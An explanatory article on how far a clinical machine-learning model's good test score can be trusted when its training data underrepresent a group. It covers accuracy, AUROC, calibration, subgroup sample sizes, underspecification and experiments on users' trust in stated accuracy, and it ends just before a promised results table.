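# How people judge the reliability of a machine-learning model that performed well despite an unrepresentative training set

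## What do "unrepresentative training set" and "performed well" mean?

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, or will develop one, from facts such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Some are short formulas, and others are machine-learning systems that find patterns in very large sets of records. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports that there are over 300 models for cardiovascular disease and over 600 for the course of covid-19, but that very few models have reached routine practice.

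Suppose a company offers a hospital a machine-learning model and reports an accuracy of 90%. The documentation shows that almost everyone whose records were used to train the model was a man, but half of the hospital's patients are women. The staff have to decide how much the 90% should reassure them, which is a separate question from how much it will. Both depend on what exactly performed well, on whom it was tested, and what is wrong with the training data.

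### Training, testing and use

Developers start with the records of patients whose outcomes they already know. The *training set* is the part of those records that the model learns from. A computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. A good fit to these records proves very little because, as Lones explains in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a sufficiently complex model can learn its training set entirely and still capture nothing that holds for new cases. Developers therefore keep some records out of training, called the *test set*, and measure the model's performance on those.

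The *target population* is the group of people the model will be used on. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the population in the narrow sense, such as adults with chest pain, from the setting, such as an emergency department, because a change in either can change how well a model works. In the hospital's case, the training set is nearly all male, the target population is half female, and nobody has yet told the staff who was in the test set.

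Medical writers call testing "validation". *Internal validation* uses data from the same source as the training set, and *external validation* uses data from a different source, such as another hospital. (Machine-learning researchers also speak of a "validation set", by which they mean a third batch of records that guides choices during training.)

### What the performance figures measure

The ADNEX model can illustrate all the usual measures. It estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant in women about to have surgery. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, examined its results for 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer. To turn each probability into a yes or no, they classed women with an estimated risk of 10% or more as high risk.

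| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| High risk according to ADNEX | 414 | 164 |
| Low risk according to ADNEX | 20 | 296 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, which here is 414 plus 296 out of 894, or 79%. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, which is 414 of 434, or 95%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, which is 296 of 460, or 64%. Specificity is low largely because the cut-off was set at 10%. That cut-off makes sense only if doctors would accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer treated, in which case 164 false alarms are tolerable if the model misses only 20 cancers.

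Accuracy doesn't show this trade-off, and it can be very misleading when a condition is rare. Lones describes a data set in which 90% of the examples belong to one class. A program that always predicts that class is 90% accurate but useless. The company's 90% figure could in principle have arisen this way.

*AUROC* does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, meaning that in about 91 of every 100 pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, the woman with cancer had the higher estimated risk.

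*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The risks that ADNEX assigned to the 894 women add up to about 353 expected cancers, but there were 434, 23% more, so the model underestimated the risk on average. AUROC can't reveal this because it depends only on the ranking. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would not change the AUROC, although no woman would then come anywhere near the threshold for major surgery. A model trained on men could likewise rank women correctly but give them all risks that are too low. The measures that Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting for medical models, which do not include plain accuracy, are AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness that weighs the two kinds of error, and a plot of the predicted risks.

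### Two senses of "representative"

Statisticians have argued over representative samples since 1895, when the Norwegian Anders Kiær proposed surveying an "approximate miniature" of a population instead of counting everybody. In 1979 William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller reviewed how scientists and journalists used the term and found half a dozen meanings, including unsupported praise for a data set. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) extended their work to machine learning. Two of the meanings matter most for prediction models.

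A sample is a *miniature* of a population if each group has the same share in both, so if women are 50% of the patients, they are also 50% of the sample. A sample has *coverage* if every relevant group contributes enough cases for the model to learn from, whatever its share. The number needed depends on the task. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) gives the example of a medical data set that needs at least 200 cases in each category.

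A sample can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In the census data that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used, Native Americans are 0.9% of the people in California. A perfect miniature of 1,000 Californians would contain nine of them, far too few to learn anything particular to the group. A miniature with 200 Native Americans would need more than 22,000 people. Drawing 200 people from each of the nine racial categories in the data would solve the coverage problem with only 1,800 people, but the sample would no longer resemble California, because Native Americans would make up 11% of it.

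Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared miniature samples of the California data with coverage samples, in which people with unusual combinations of characteristics had a higher chance of selection. Each sample had about 31,000 people. They trained simple linear models on the samples to predict income from age, education, working hours, sex, race and a few other facts. On other Californians, the models trained on miniature samples did better, with an average squared error about 5% lower than that of the models trained on coverage samples. When they applied the same models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage samples gave better results in 41 of the 50 places, by 4% on average. Coverage also reduced the disparities between White and Native American people on the two fairness measures they used. Because these were linear models of income, the percentages should not be applied to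 hospital models that predict disease, but the direction of the results is still informative. A miniature sample suits a model that will be used on the population it was drawn from and whose users care about the average error, while coverage helps when the model will be used elsewhere or when errors in small groups matter.

Authors often fail to say which they mean. Chasalow and Levy note that "representation bias" may refer to a group that has less than its proper share of the data, or to one that has its proper share but is still too small for the model to serve it well. More data in the right proportions would fix the first problem. Fixing the second may require deliberately over-sampling the group, which makes the data less representative in the miniature sense. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard surveyed 108 papers presenting new data sets from one 2021 conference track. Of these, 61% appealed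 to some idea of coverage and 14% to a miniature. Ten described their data as representative without giving any justification.

The nearly all-male training set is unrepresentative in both senses at a hospital where half of the patients are women. At a hospital that treats almost only men, it would reflect the mix of patients but still provide little information about the few women there. A kidney-injury model trained on the records of US veterans, about 94% of them men, raises this difficulty. A data set is therefore representative only of a particular population. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a paper on skin-cancer detection, goes further and argues that even a perfect sample of one population gives no information about how a model will perform in another.

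A training set is also representative only in certain respects. Kiær hoped for a sample that would match the population on every variable at once, which Chasalow and Levy call impossible because there is no end to the variables and their combinations. Someone therefore has to judge which variables matter. A training set made up only of patients whose surnames begin with A to M differs from the target population, but that difference is unlikely to affect predictions of kidney injury. Differences in sex, age, skin tone or hospital are more likely to affect them. When judging a model, then, a training set is *unrepresentative* if it differs from the target population in ways that could affect the predictions, though only testing can show whether the predictions are actually worse.

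### Three readings of "performed well"

The company's 90% most likely comes from a test set that its developers split off at random from their own records. If 95% of those records belong to men, about 95% of the test patients will be men too, and errors on the few women will barely change the overall score. Researchers sometimes call such a test set independent. Collins and colleagues consider this a misnomer because both sets come from the same source, even though no patient appears in both. Lones makes the same point with photographs. If the training and test pictures all show objects outdoors on a sunny day, a good score doesn't show how well the model works in rain. If one piece of equipment took all the pictures, the test can't show whether the model has learned the quirks of that equipment.

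*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* by Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describes a similar case, a deep-learning model for spotting hip fractures on X-rays. On a randomly chosen test set, its AUROC was 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, body mass, pain and recent falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Most of the original score had come from who the patients were and how the hospitals had handled them. The random test set shared those patterns with the training set, so the score looked sound.

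"Performed well" means more if the test patients resemble the target population. Sperrin and colleagues call such a test *targeted validation*. In their example, Hospital B in London wants to adopt a model for diagnosing heart attacks that already serves Hospital A in Manchester. Even though the model is the same, Hospital B needs a new test on patients like its own. Sperrin and colleagues therefore object to calling any model simply "validated", since it can only be validated *for* a certain population and setting.

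External validation does not automatically meet this standard. If a second hospital also treated only men, a test there would count as external, but staff still wouldn't know how well the model works for women. Still, data from elsewhere often expose a weakness. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUROC was 0.76 on their development data and 0.64 on outside data. About a third of that drop arose because the outside patients, who came from clinical trials, were more alike and so harder to tell apart. Sperrin and colleagues add that a careful internal validation may be all that a hospital needs if the development data are plentiful and already match the intended patients.

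Finally, the hospital might take "performed well" to mean that the model keeps working on the wards. No earlier test can guarantee this, because patients and treatments change. For example, EuroSCORE is a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its ranking of patients held up, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, but its calibration worsened. At the start of the period, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die and 4.1% did; by the end, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died.

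Using a model can also distort the evidence of how well it performs. If doctors act on a warning and prevent the harm, a correct prediction will look wrong. It is more worrying when use makes a model look right. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly whatever anyone does, so doctors withhold treatment and the patients do badly. The prediction has come true, and the model's measured accuracy stays high. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe such harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. They argue that evaluators should look at how a model affects treatment decisions and patients' health, because a model with good discrimination and calibration after deployment can still harm patients.

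### Reliability, trust and reliance

*Perceived reliability* is how likely a user thinks the model is to be right in a particular use. It can differ from how often the model is right for the hospital's own patients, which depends only on the model and those patients. Suppose the model is right for 90% of the test patients but for only 75% of the women on one ward. A nurse who reads the company's 90% figure correctly but expects the same accuracy for these women will overestimate how often the model is right for them.

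The vocabulary of testing may encourage this mistake. Collins and colleagues warn that readers can take "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use, when it may mean only that someone ran a test. Chasalow and Levy see a similar danger in "representative", which gives data authority that may be unwarranted.

How much users say they trust a model can differ from how much they rely on it. Researchers measure *reported trust* by asking users, for instance for a rating from 1 to 7. *Reliance* is how often users follow the model's output. A doctor who gives the model a 3 may still follow it in nearly every case at the end of a long shift, and a patient may insist on a second opinion despite giving it a 6. Lower trust ratings after people learn about an all-male training set therefore don't show that anyone would treat a female patient differently. Reliance is hard to observe because a doctor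 who agrees with the model might have reached the same diagnosis without it, but an experimenter can record the doctor's answer before and after the output appears.

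## How much does a good test result show if the training set was unrepresentative?

A good test score should reassure a user about a patient only to the extent that the test set included enough people like that patient. If it did, the make-up of the training set matters surprisingly little; otherwise it can matter a good deal. Both claims follow from fairly simple arithmetic, which also provides a standard for assessing users' judgements. By that standard, a doctor who dismisses a sound test on women because the training set was male ignores good evidence, which is the opposite of the overconfident nurse's mistake.

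### What an overall score implies for a small group

A model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies in the different groups, with each group weighted by its share of the test set:

overall accuracy = sum over groups of (share of group) × (accuracy in group)

Suppose the hospital's model is right for 92% of men and 70% of women, and men make up 94% of the test set. The overall accuracy is 0.94 × 0.92 + 0.06 × 0.70, or about 0.91. The poor result among women lowers it by little more than one percentage point. On the hospital's wards, where half of the patients are women, the accuracy would be 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.81. The staff would see about twice as many errors as they would expect from the company's figure.

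A user who knows only the overall accuracy of 0.91 can't calculate the accuracy for women. The model might be right for every woman in the test set and 90% of the men, or wrong for every woman and right for 97% of the men. If half of the test patients were women, however, a score of 0.91 would guarantee an accuracy of at least 0.82 for them, because even perfect accuracy for the men would contribute only 0.50 to the score.

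To address this, people can ask the company for separate results for women, but these may be based on very few patients. A test set of 1,000 patients with 6% women includes 60 women. If the model is right for 42 of them, its measured accuracy is 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.80. (Such an interval contains the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples.) For the 940 men, the interval is much narrower, from about 0.90 to 0.94. To estimate the women's accuracy to within five percentage points, the company would need about 320 women. That would take more than 5,000 test patients if it keeps sampling at random, so deliberately recruiting more women would be much cheaper.

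Sensitivity is even harder to estimate because only people with the condition count towards it. If one woman in ten has the condition, the 60 women include six cases. A model that flags five of the six has a measured sensitivity of 0.83 and an interval from 0.44 to 0.97.

Published studies have the same problem. *Development and internal validation of a radiomics-clinical combined model* describes a model that predicts whether drug treatment before surgery will clear breast cancer from the lymph nodes in the armpit. For one tumour type, with 26 test patients, the AUROC was 0.714 with an interval from 0.515 to 0.882, so the model could be close to guessing or very good. Another type had six test patients, too few for any estimate. Small groups can also make a model look better than it is. In *Prediction of Moderate-to-Severe Sepsis-Associated Acute Kidney Injury*, the AUROC on outside data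 was suspiciously high for patients with serious liver disease, who made up 1% to 2% of the total. The researchers attributed this to the size of the group and advised particular caution with such patients.

Checking many groups at once adds another problem, because the most alarming figure will often come from a small group, where results vary more by chance. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict death in intensive care across 158 subgroups, scoring each group by how far the models' AUROCs differed and how many of its patients died. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest score, but there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion. Only the broader group of all heart patients had both a clear signal and adequate numbers.

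### Why the overall AUROC is not an average

AUROC does not obey the formula for accuracy, because it compares pairs of patients, one with the condition and one without, and the two may belong to different groups. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) sets out the correct breakdown. With men and women, there are four kinds of pair:

overall AUROC = (share of pairs with two men) × (AUROC among men) + (share of pairs with two women) × (AUROC among women) + two similar terms for the mixed pairs

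One mixed term covers sick women paired with healthy men, and the other covers sick men paired with healthy women. If 94% of the sick and 94% of the healthy are men, then 88.4% of the pairs consist of two men and 11.3% are mixed. The model's ranking of women against each other therefore affects only 0.36% of pairs, or about one in 280. A user who knows the overall AUROC and the men's AUROC cannot calculate the women's, because the mixed terms are also unknown.

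The mixed pairs can pull the overall figure below the result in every group. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, constructed a score that ranks patients perfectly within each group but places everyone in one group above everyone in the other. With two groups of equal size, the overall AUROC is only 0.75. By their formula, the same score would have an AUROC of 0.94 if the groups made up 94% and 6% of the patients. They also compared 35 methods for estimating when a language model's answers are wrong. In 66 of the 595 possible comparisons between two methods, one method did better on each of four tasks separately but worse on some mixture of them.

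In medicine, by contrast, the mixed pairs often raise the overall AUROC. *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio Approach the Discrimination of Fifty-Four Model Inputs* reports that a model of high blood pressure in Chile had an AUROC of 0.890 overall but only 0.742 to 0.760 within each of three age bands. High blood pressure is much more common in old age, so a pair with an old patient who has the condition and a young one who doesn't is easy to rank. Within an age band, these easy pairs disappear. The study's interpretation that the drop is expected and does not show a defect in the model seems right. Still, a doctor who sees only patients over 65 should expect an AUROC of about 0.75 rather than 0.89.

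### Weighing two hypotheses about women

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, can show how much a score in the accuracy example should change someone's mind. Suppose a doctor knows that the model is right for 92% of men and considers two hypotheses about women. Either the model works equally well for them, or it fails and is right for only 70% of them. After seeing a test result, the doctor should multiply the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the result is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

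On the skewed test set of 940 men and 60 women, a model that works equally well in men and women should get about 920 patients right, and a model that fails in women should get about 907. Chance commonly moves these totals by about nine in either direction. A reported accuracy of 0.91, meaning 905 to 914 correct answers, would occur in about 41% of such tests if the model fails in women and in about 22% if it works equally well. A doctor who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance that the model fails in women at about 65%.

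On a test set of 500 men and 500 women, a model that works equally well in both sexes would be expected to get 920 cases right, and one that fails in women 810. A score of 0.91 is still unremarkable for the first model but practically impossible for the second. The table gives the likelihood ratios for these results and a few others.

| What the doctor learns | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of 0.91, with 60 women among 1,000 test patients | 1.9 to 1 for "fails in women" |
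| Overall accuracy of 0.92, with 60 women among 1,000 test patients | 2.5 to 1 for "works equally well" |
| The model was right for 42 of 60 women | over 200,000 to 1 for "fails in women" |
| The model was right for 55 of 60 women | over 4,000 to 1 for "works equally well" |
| Overall accuracy of 0.91, with 500 women among 1,000 test patients | over a trillion to 1 for "works equally well" |

The same test can produce both a result of 42 out of 60 for women and an overall score of 0.91, but averaging removes nearly all the information about women. Sixty women are too few to measure accuracy to within a few points, but enough to distinguish 0.92 from 0.70. They are much less useful for finer distinctions, since 42 out of 60 would favour 0.70 over 0.80 by only about five to one.

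These ratios overstate how informative the overall score is, because they assume that the doctor knows the model's accuracy for men. Users usually don't know this, and then an overall score of 0.91 might mean that the model is right for 91% of men and 91% of women.

The training set affects how likely a doctor thinks failure is before seeing the test result. One doctor, worried by the lack of women in the training set, might think failure 80% likely, while a less worried colleague might say 20%. A score of 0.91 on the skewed test set should raise their estimates to about 88% and 32%, so they still disagree almost as much as before. If the model instead got that score on the balanced test set, both should regard failure as practically ruled out.

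### The case for ignoring the training data

Once training has finished, a model is a fixed rule that turns a patient's data into a prediction. How often the rule is right for the hospital's women depends on the rule and on the women. The training set helped determine the rule, but a test on the hospital's own patients directly measures how often it is right. Once that result is known, information about the training set should add little to an estimate of the model's accuracy for those patients.

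The mathematics supports this. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives a guarantee for held-out data from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. If *n* test patients are an independent random sample from a population, the probability that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by more than *e* is at most

2 × exp(−2*ne*²)

With 1,000 patients, the measured accuracy is within about 0.04 of the truth at least 95% of the time. With 60 patients, the margin is about 0.18, which is wider than the interval above because it has to cover the worst case. The formula includes the number of test patients but nothing about the training set or the model's complexity, and it holds for any fixed model, including one trained entirely on men. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) calls testing on fresh samples from the population of interest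 "mathematically sound and well-understood".

A good test result can outweigh concerns about an unrepresentative training set only if the test set is independent and comes from the target population, each group that matters has enough cases in it, the outcome labels are equally valid for all groups, and the conditions of use stay as they were during the test. If a hospital's test meets all these requirements, knowing the share of women in the training set adds almost nothing to what the hospital knows about the model's accuracy for women. Users are then right to give the training data little weight. But few real tests meet all the requirements, and what a user should conclude depends on which one fails.

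### When the requirements are not met

**Independence.** A test set stops being independent when information from it reaches the developers or the model. This can happen by accident. Lones gives the example of a developer who rescales every variable using averages from the whole data set before splitting off the test patients. Reusing the test set causes a similar problem. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that a developer who tests many models and keeps the best scorer will overestimate its performance, sometimes by a wide margin. For example, if a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the same 60 women, and each version is truly right for 70% of women but makes unrelated errors, the best will score about 81% by luck.

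Talwar asks what an evaluator can learn when the model may have seen every test example during training. Without fresh data, an evaluation can be accurate only if a limited number of cases account for nearly everything the model will handle. A transit company's chatbot comes close to meeting this condition, since passengers keep asking the price of a monthly pass, and a correct answer is useful even if the model memorised it. Hospital records with dozens of measurements seldom repeat, so a model that had memorised its test patients' records could score perfectly and still be useless for new patients.

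An independent test shows how well a model performs on people like those tested, who may differ from the people it is meant for. Sperrin and colleagues complain that researchers often choose validation data for convenience. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* describes a cardiovascular model from specialist hospitals that severely overestimated risk for patients in ordinary hospitals. Those patients were older and more often had diabetes and hypertension, but they had the predicted outcome less often. Accuracy can fall even when new test data closely imitate the original data. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, recounts how researchers rebuilt the test sets of two famous photograph collections by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15%, apparently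 because of subtle differences in the pictures.

If the test set has the wrong proportions but the women in it resemble the hospital's women, the subgroup formula solves the problem, because the staff can put in their own proportions. It doesn't help if the women differ, for example if the few in the test set were younger or had milder disease. A gap in performance between men and women can also arise because one group contains more of the difficult cases. To separate these explanations, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) compares the result in each subgroup with the result in the whole population after reweighting it to match the subgroup, for instance in its mix of patient characteristics.

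A test set with few or no women gives little evidence about how well the model will work for them, so the training set becomes one of the few remaining clues. The two doctors with starting estimates of 80% and 20% are in this position after the skewed test. Their starting estimates should depend on how often leaving a group out of the training data makes the model worse for that group, which has to be measured by experiment.

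**Valid labels.** The test compares the model's predictions with the outcomes in the records, and the records may be less accurate for some groups. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* examines one cause, unequal testing of patients. Suppose 100 women develop a kidney injury, but doctors order the necessary blood test for only 60 of them. The other 40 go into the records as healthy. A model that flags exactly those 60 will appear perfect, and a better model that flags all 100 will appear to raise 40 false alarms. A larger or better balanced test set would only make this wrong ranking look more certain. A model trained on the same records has probably learned the same mistake, and it will score higher on the test for repeating it. To find the problem, one would need to know where the labels in both sets came from, because the percentage of women in either set would not reveal it.

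Even a perfect test shows only how a model performs under the conditions of that test. Groh distinguishes changes in the inputs, such as patients' ages, from changes in how common the outcome is and changes in how the inputs relate to the outcome. A new drug that raises a blood marker without harming the kidneys would change how the marker relates to kidney disease. This could make a model's predictions for women less accurate even if the hospital had tested the model on thousands of women. Van Calster and colleagues add that measurement procedures vary between places and over time. Such changes are a good reason to repeat tests, but a recent test on the right patients is still much better evidence than the training set alone.

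### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that two models with the same training set and the same test score often differ in how well they cope with new conditions. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that all do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Which of these models it produces depends on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training.

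Their simplest illustration is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, infections initially grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus 1/D, where D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate the growth rate, but not the transmission rate and D separately. Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days fits perfectly (0.3 − 1/10), and so does a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days (0.7 − 1/2). No test on the early data could distinguish the two forecasts, but at the peak of the epidemic, the first has about 30% of the population infected at once and the second has less than 5%.

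The same thing happens with real patients. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic data. The models differed only in which gene variants they used from clusters that people tend to inherit together. They were trained on mostly British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and did about equally well on other British participants. Their results varied far more on participants from other backgrounds, and a model's rank in the British test was a poor predictor of its rank in the test on those participants (the correlation was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

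They also retrained the kidney-injury model for US veterans 15 times on the same records of 703,782 patients, using three types of neural network and five random starting points for each. All 15 versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure of how well a model finds rare events without too many false alarms. The researchers then altered the records used for testing by shifting the times of all entries and removing blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes don't affect a patient's kidneys, but the timing and choice of tests reflect hospital routines, which a model can use as a shortcut. The scores fell and varied more between versions. When two versions differed only in their random starting point, the alterations changed their decisions mostly for different patients. A version trained without any time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test, so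 a good score did not require the shortcut. The experiment altered only times and blood tests, so it gives no direct evidence about women.

Results from medical images were less clear. Ten versions of a model for diabetic eye disease agreed closely on images from cameras in the training set, but less closely on images from a camera that wasn't in it. Ten versions of a skin-disease model varied in accuracy within several skin types, but for most of these types the variation could be due to the small number of images. The differences looked systematic for only one fairly dark skin type, and D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

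In the hospital's case, a nearly all-male training set places few constraints on how a model handles female patients, so two versions could both score 0.91 even if one works well for women and the other works badly. The lack of women in the data is therefore a reason to be uncertain about the model, but it doesn't by itself show that the model is bad for women. Only a test on women can distinguish the good versions from the bad ones.

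More recent work shows that equally good models can disagree even without a change of population. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 models on five kinds of medical image, in batches of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. With two exceptions, the models in a batch were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. But the share of images on which they did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one batch of blood-cell models to 50% for one batch of breast-ultrasound models. An image counted if even one of the 50 models differed from the rest, so the 50% is less serious than it sounds. Disagreement was lower where accuracy was higher. Even so, some patients would get a different diagnosis if the developer had started from other random numbers. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running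 several models together and passing a case to a human expert when the models disagree.

When researchers compare many models, those with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data too, which suggests that a good test result is some evidence of how a model will perform on other data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that this pattern is partly an effect of averaging. They trained 1,800 models to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays using images from four collections, and tested them on a fifth. Over all 71,433 new images, the correlation between accuracy on the old and new data was 0.86. But the researchers picked out 55,000 of those images, about three quarters, on which the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the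 old data tended to do worse on them.

A computer searched for the images that would produce this reversal, so the reversal looks more dramatic than it would in a random sample. The researchers guarded against a fluke by checking the selection on models not used in the search. The result therefore shows that large groups of this kind exist, but not that a group a doctor would name in advance, such as women, will be one of them.

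If a hospital can't yet test a model on enough of its own patients, it can at least look for behaviour that makes no medical sense. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) does this for a model of prostate cancer risk, by checking whether predicted risk moves steadily in the direction clinicians expect as a single risk factor increases. Such a check can expose a bad model, but passing it doesn't show how accurate the model is. Underspecification also means that if the company retrains its model on the same records and again reports 0.91, the hospital's earlier test on women applies only to the old version, and staff need to repeat it.

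## How do people judge a model's reliability from its reported accuracy?

People follow a model's predictions more often when they hear that it scored well, but the effect is modest and shrinks once they have seen how the model does on their own cases. The main evidence comes from *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), in which people predicted, with help from a machine-learning model, whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a date again.

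### The speed-dating experiments

The first experiment had 1,994 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each participant judged 40 real dates. For each one, they read a profile of the two people, including how one had rated the other, and made a prediction. Then they saw the model's prediction and could change their own.

The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy. They told the others that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set of speed daters. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that reached those accuracies on 500 held-out speed daters. They used 40 dates on which all four models made the same predictions, 80% of them correct, so everyone received the same advice and only the stated accuracy differed.

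Yin and colleagues measured reliance in two ways. The *agreement fraction* is the share of a person's final answers that match the model's. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the model's answer. Someone who agrees with the model on 14 of 20 dates from the start and switches on two of the other six has an agreement fraction of 0.80 and a switch fraction of 0.33. The switch fraction is the better sign of influence, because people can agree with a model by coincidence.

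Halfway through, a screen showed participants how many of the first 20 dates they and the model had each predicted correctly, but not which ones. The table gives the effect of stated accuracy before and after this feedback as η², the share of the variation between participants that stated accuracy accounts for.

| Measure | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
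| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Reported trust, from 1 to 10 | 0.049 | 0.008 |

Even before the feedback, stated accuracy explained only about 4% to 6% of the variation. Participants told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than those told 60%, 70% or nothing, but there was little difference within either group. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises the change as a rise in agreement from about 75% to about 80%. Half of the participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, which made no detectable difference.

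After the feedback, the effect of stated accuracy fell to roughly a fifth of its former size. A second experiment, with 757 people, tested whether this drop depended on how well the model had done. Participants read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate, then learned that it had been right on 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates. Among those who saw a perfect record, people told "90%" still followed the model more than people told "60%". Among those who saw 55%, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

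The third experiment, with 1,042 people, qualifies that result. It combined stated accuracies of 50% and 90% with observed accuracies of 55%, 80% and 100%, and everyone saw the same predictions in the second half. Observed accuracy changed how often people followed the model, regardless of the stated accuracy. But stated accuracy also had an effect, even on people who had seen the model get only 55% right. Yin and colleagues suspect that the wider gap between the stated accuracies made this effect easier to detect. Seeing a model perform poorly therefore weakens the influence of a high stated accuracy, but may not remove it.

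### Was the reaction to feedback reasonable?

If a model is right 90% of the time on cases like the user's, the chance that it makes nine or more errors in 20 is less than one in 10,000. A participant who was told the model was 90% accurate but saw it get only 55% right therefore had very good reason to think that the stated figure did not apply to these dates, and so to ignore it.

Participants in the first experiment who read that the model was 95% accurate then saw it make four errors in 20, which would happen less than 2% of the time if that accuracy held for their dates. Yet their agreement with the model went up after the feedback, as it did in every other group. From an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues concluded that people mostly compare the model's results with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model on the first 20 dates. The rest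 seem to have given more weight to the model outperforming them than to it falling short of its reported accuracy.

That is a sensible way to decide whether to take advice. A person who is right 60% of the time gains by following a model that is right 80% of the time, even if the instructions listed its accuracy as 95%. But users who decide this way can notice a shortfall without asking what caused it, and the cause might matter a great deal for some of their cases. The exception was participants who read that the model was 90% accurate and saw it reach 55%. They did not clearly increase their reliance on it even if their own score was below 55%, so a very large shortfall does seem to count against a model.

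Twenty cases are also a small sample. If a model gets 16 of 20 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 0.58 to 0.92. A user's own experience can also underrepresent the same groups as a skewed test set. A doctor whose patients are 94% men will see about one woman in every 20 patients, and could watch the model do well for weeks without learning much about how well it works for women.

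### What users may read into the figure

Participants read a sentence about the model's past accuracy on other people. To apply that figure to the dates they were judging, they had to assume that those dates resembled the tested ones. In the first experiment, this assumption was wrong for everyone who received a figure. Participants who read 95% should have expected one error in 20 predictions, and those who read 60% should have expected eight, but both groups saw four. Those given the higher figure relied more on identical advice, so they must have applied the figure to their own cases at least in part.

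Users who know only one accuracy figure may also assume that it holds for every group, since they have no other to apply. Yin and colleagues showed participants dating profiles that listed gender, age and race, but gave them a single accuracy for all speed daters, as did the feedback screen. The model was not made more accurate for some groups than for others, so the results can't show whether participants assumed that it was equally accurate for all.

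Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, come closest to measuring how much people believe a stated accuracy. They repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and asked after every prediction how likely it was to be right, which is almost exactly what perceived reliability means. They also showed participants the model's *confidence*, its estimate of the chance that a particular prediction is correct.

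Before feedback, in the groups whose model was right 55% of the time, participants told that the model was 90% accurate rated its individual predictions only 2.7 percentage points more likely to be correct than participants told it was 60% accurate. High confidence scores raised the same rating by 7.2 points. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that the confidence score may have served as an anchor because it used the same scale as the question. The stated accuracy might have had more effect without the confidence score.

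After feedback, the researchers could compare all the groups on the same predictions. The table shows the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

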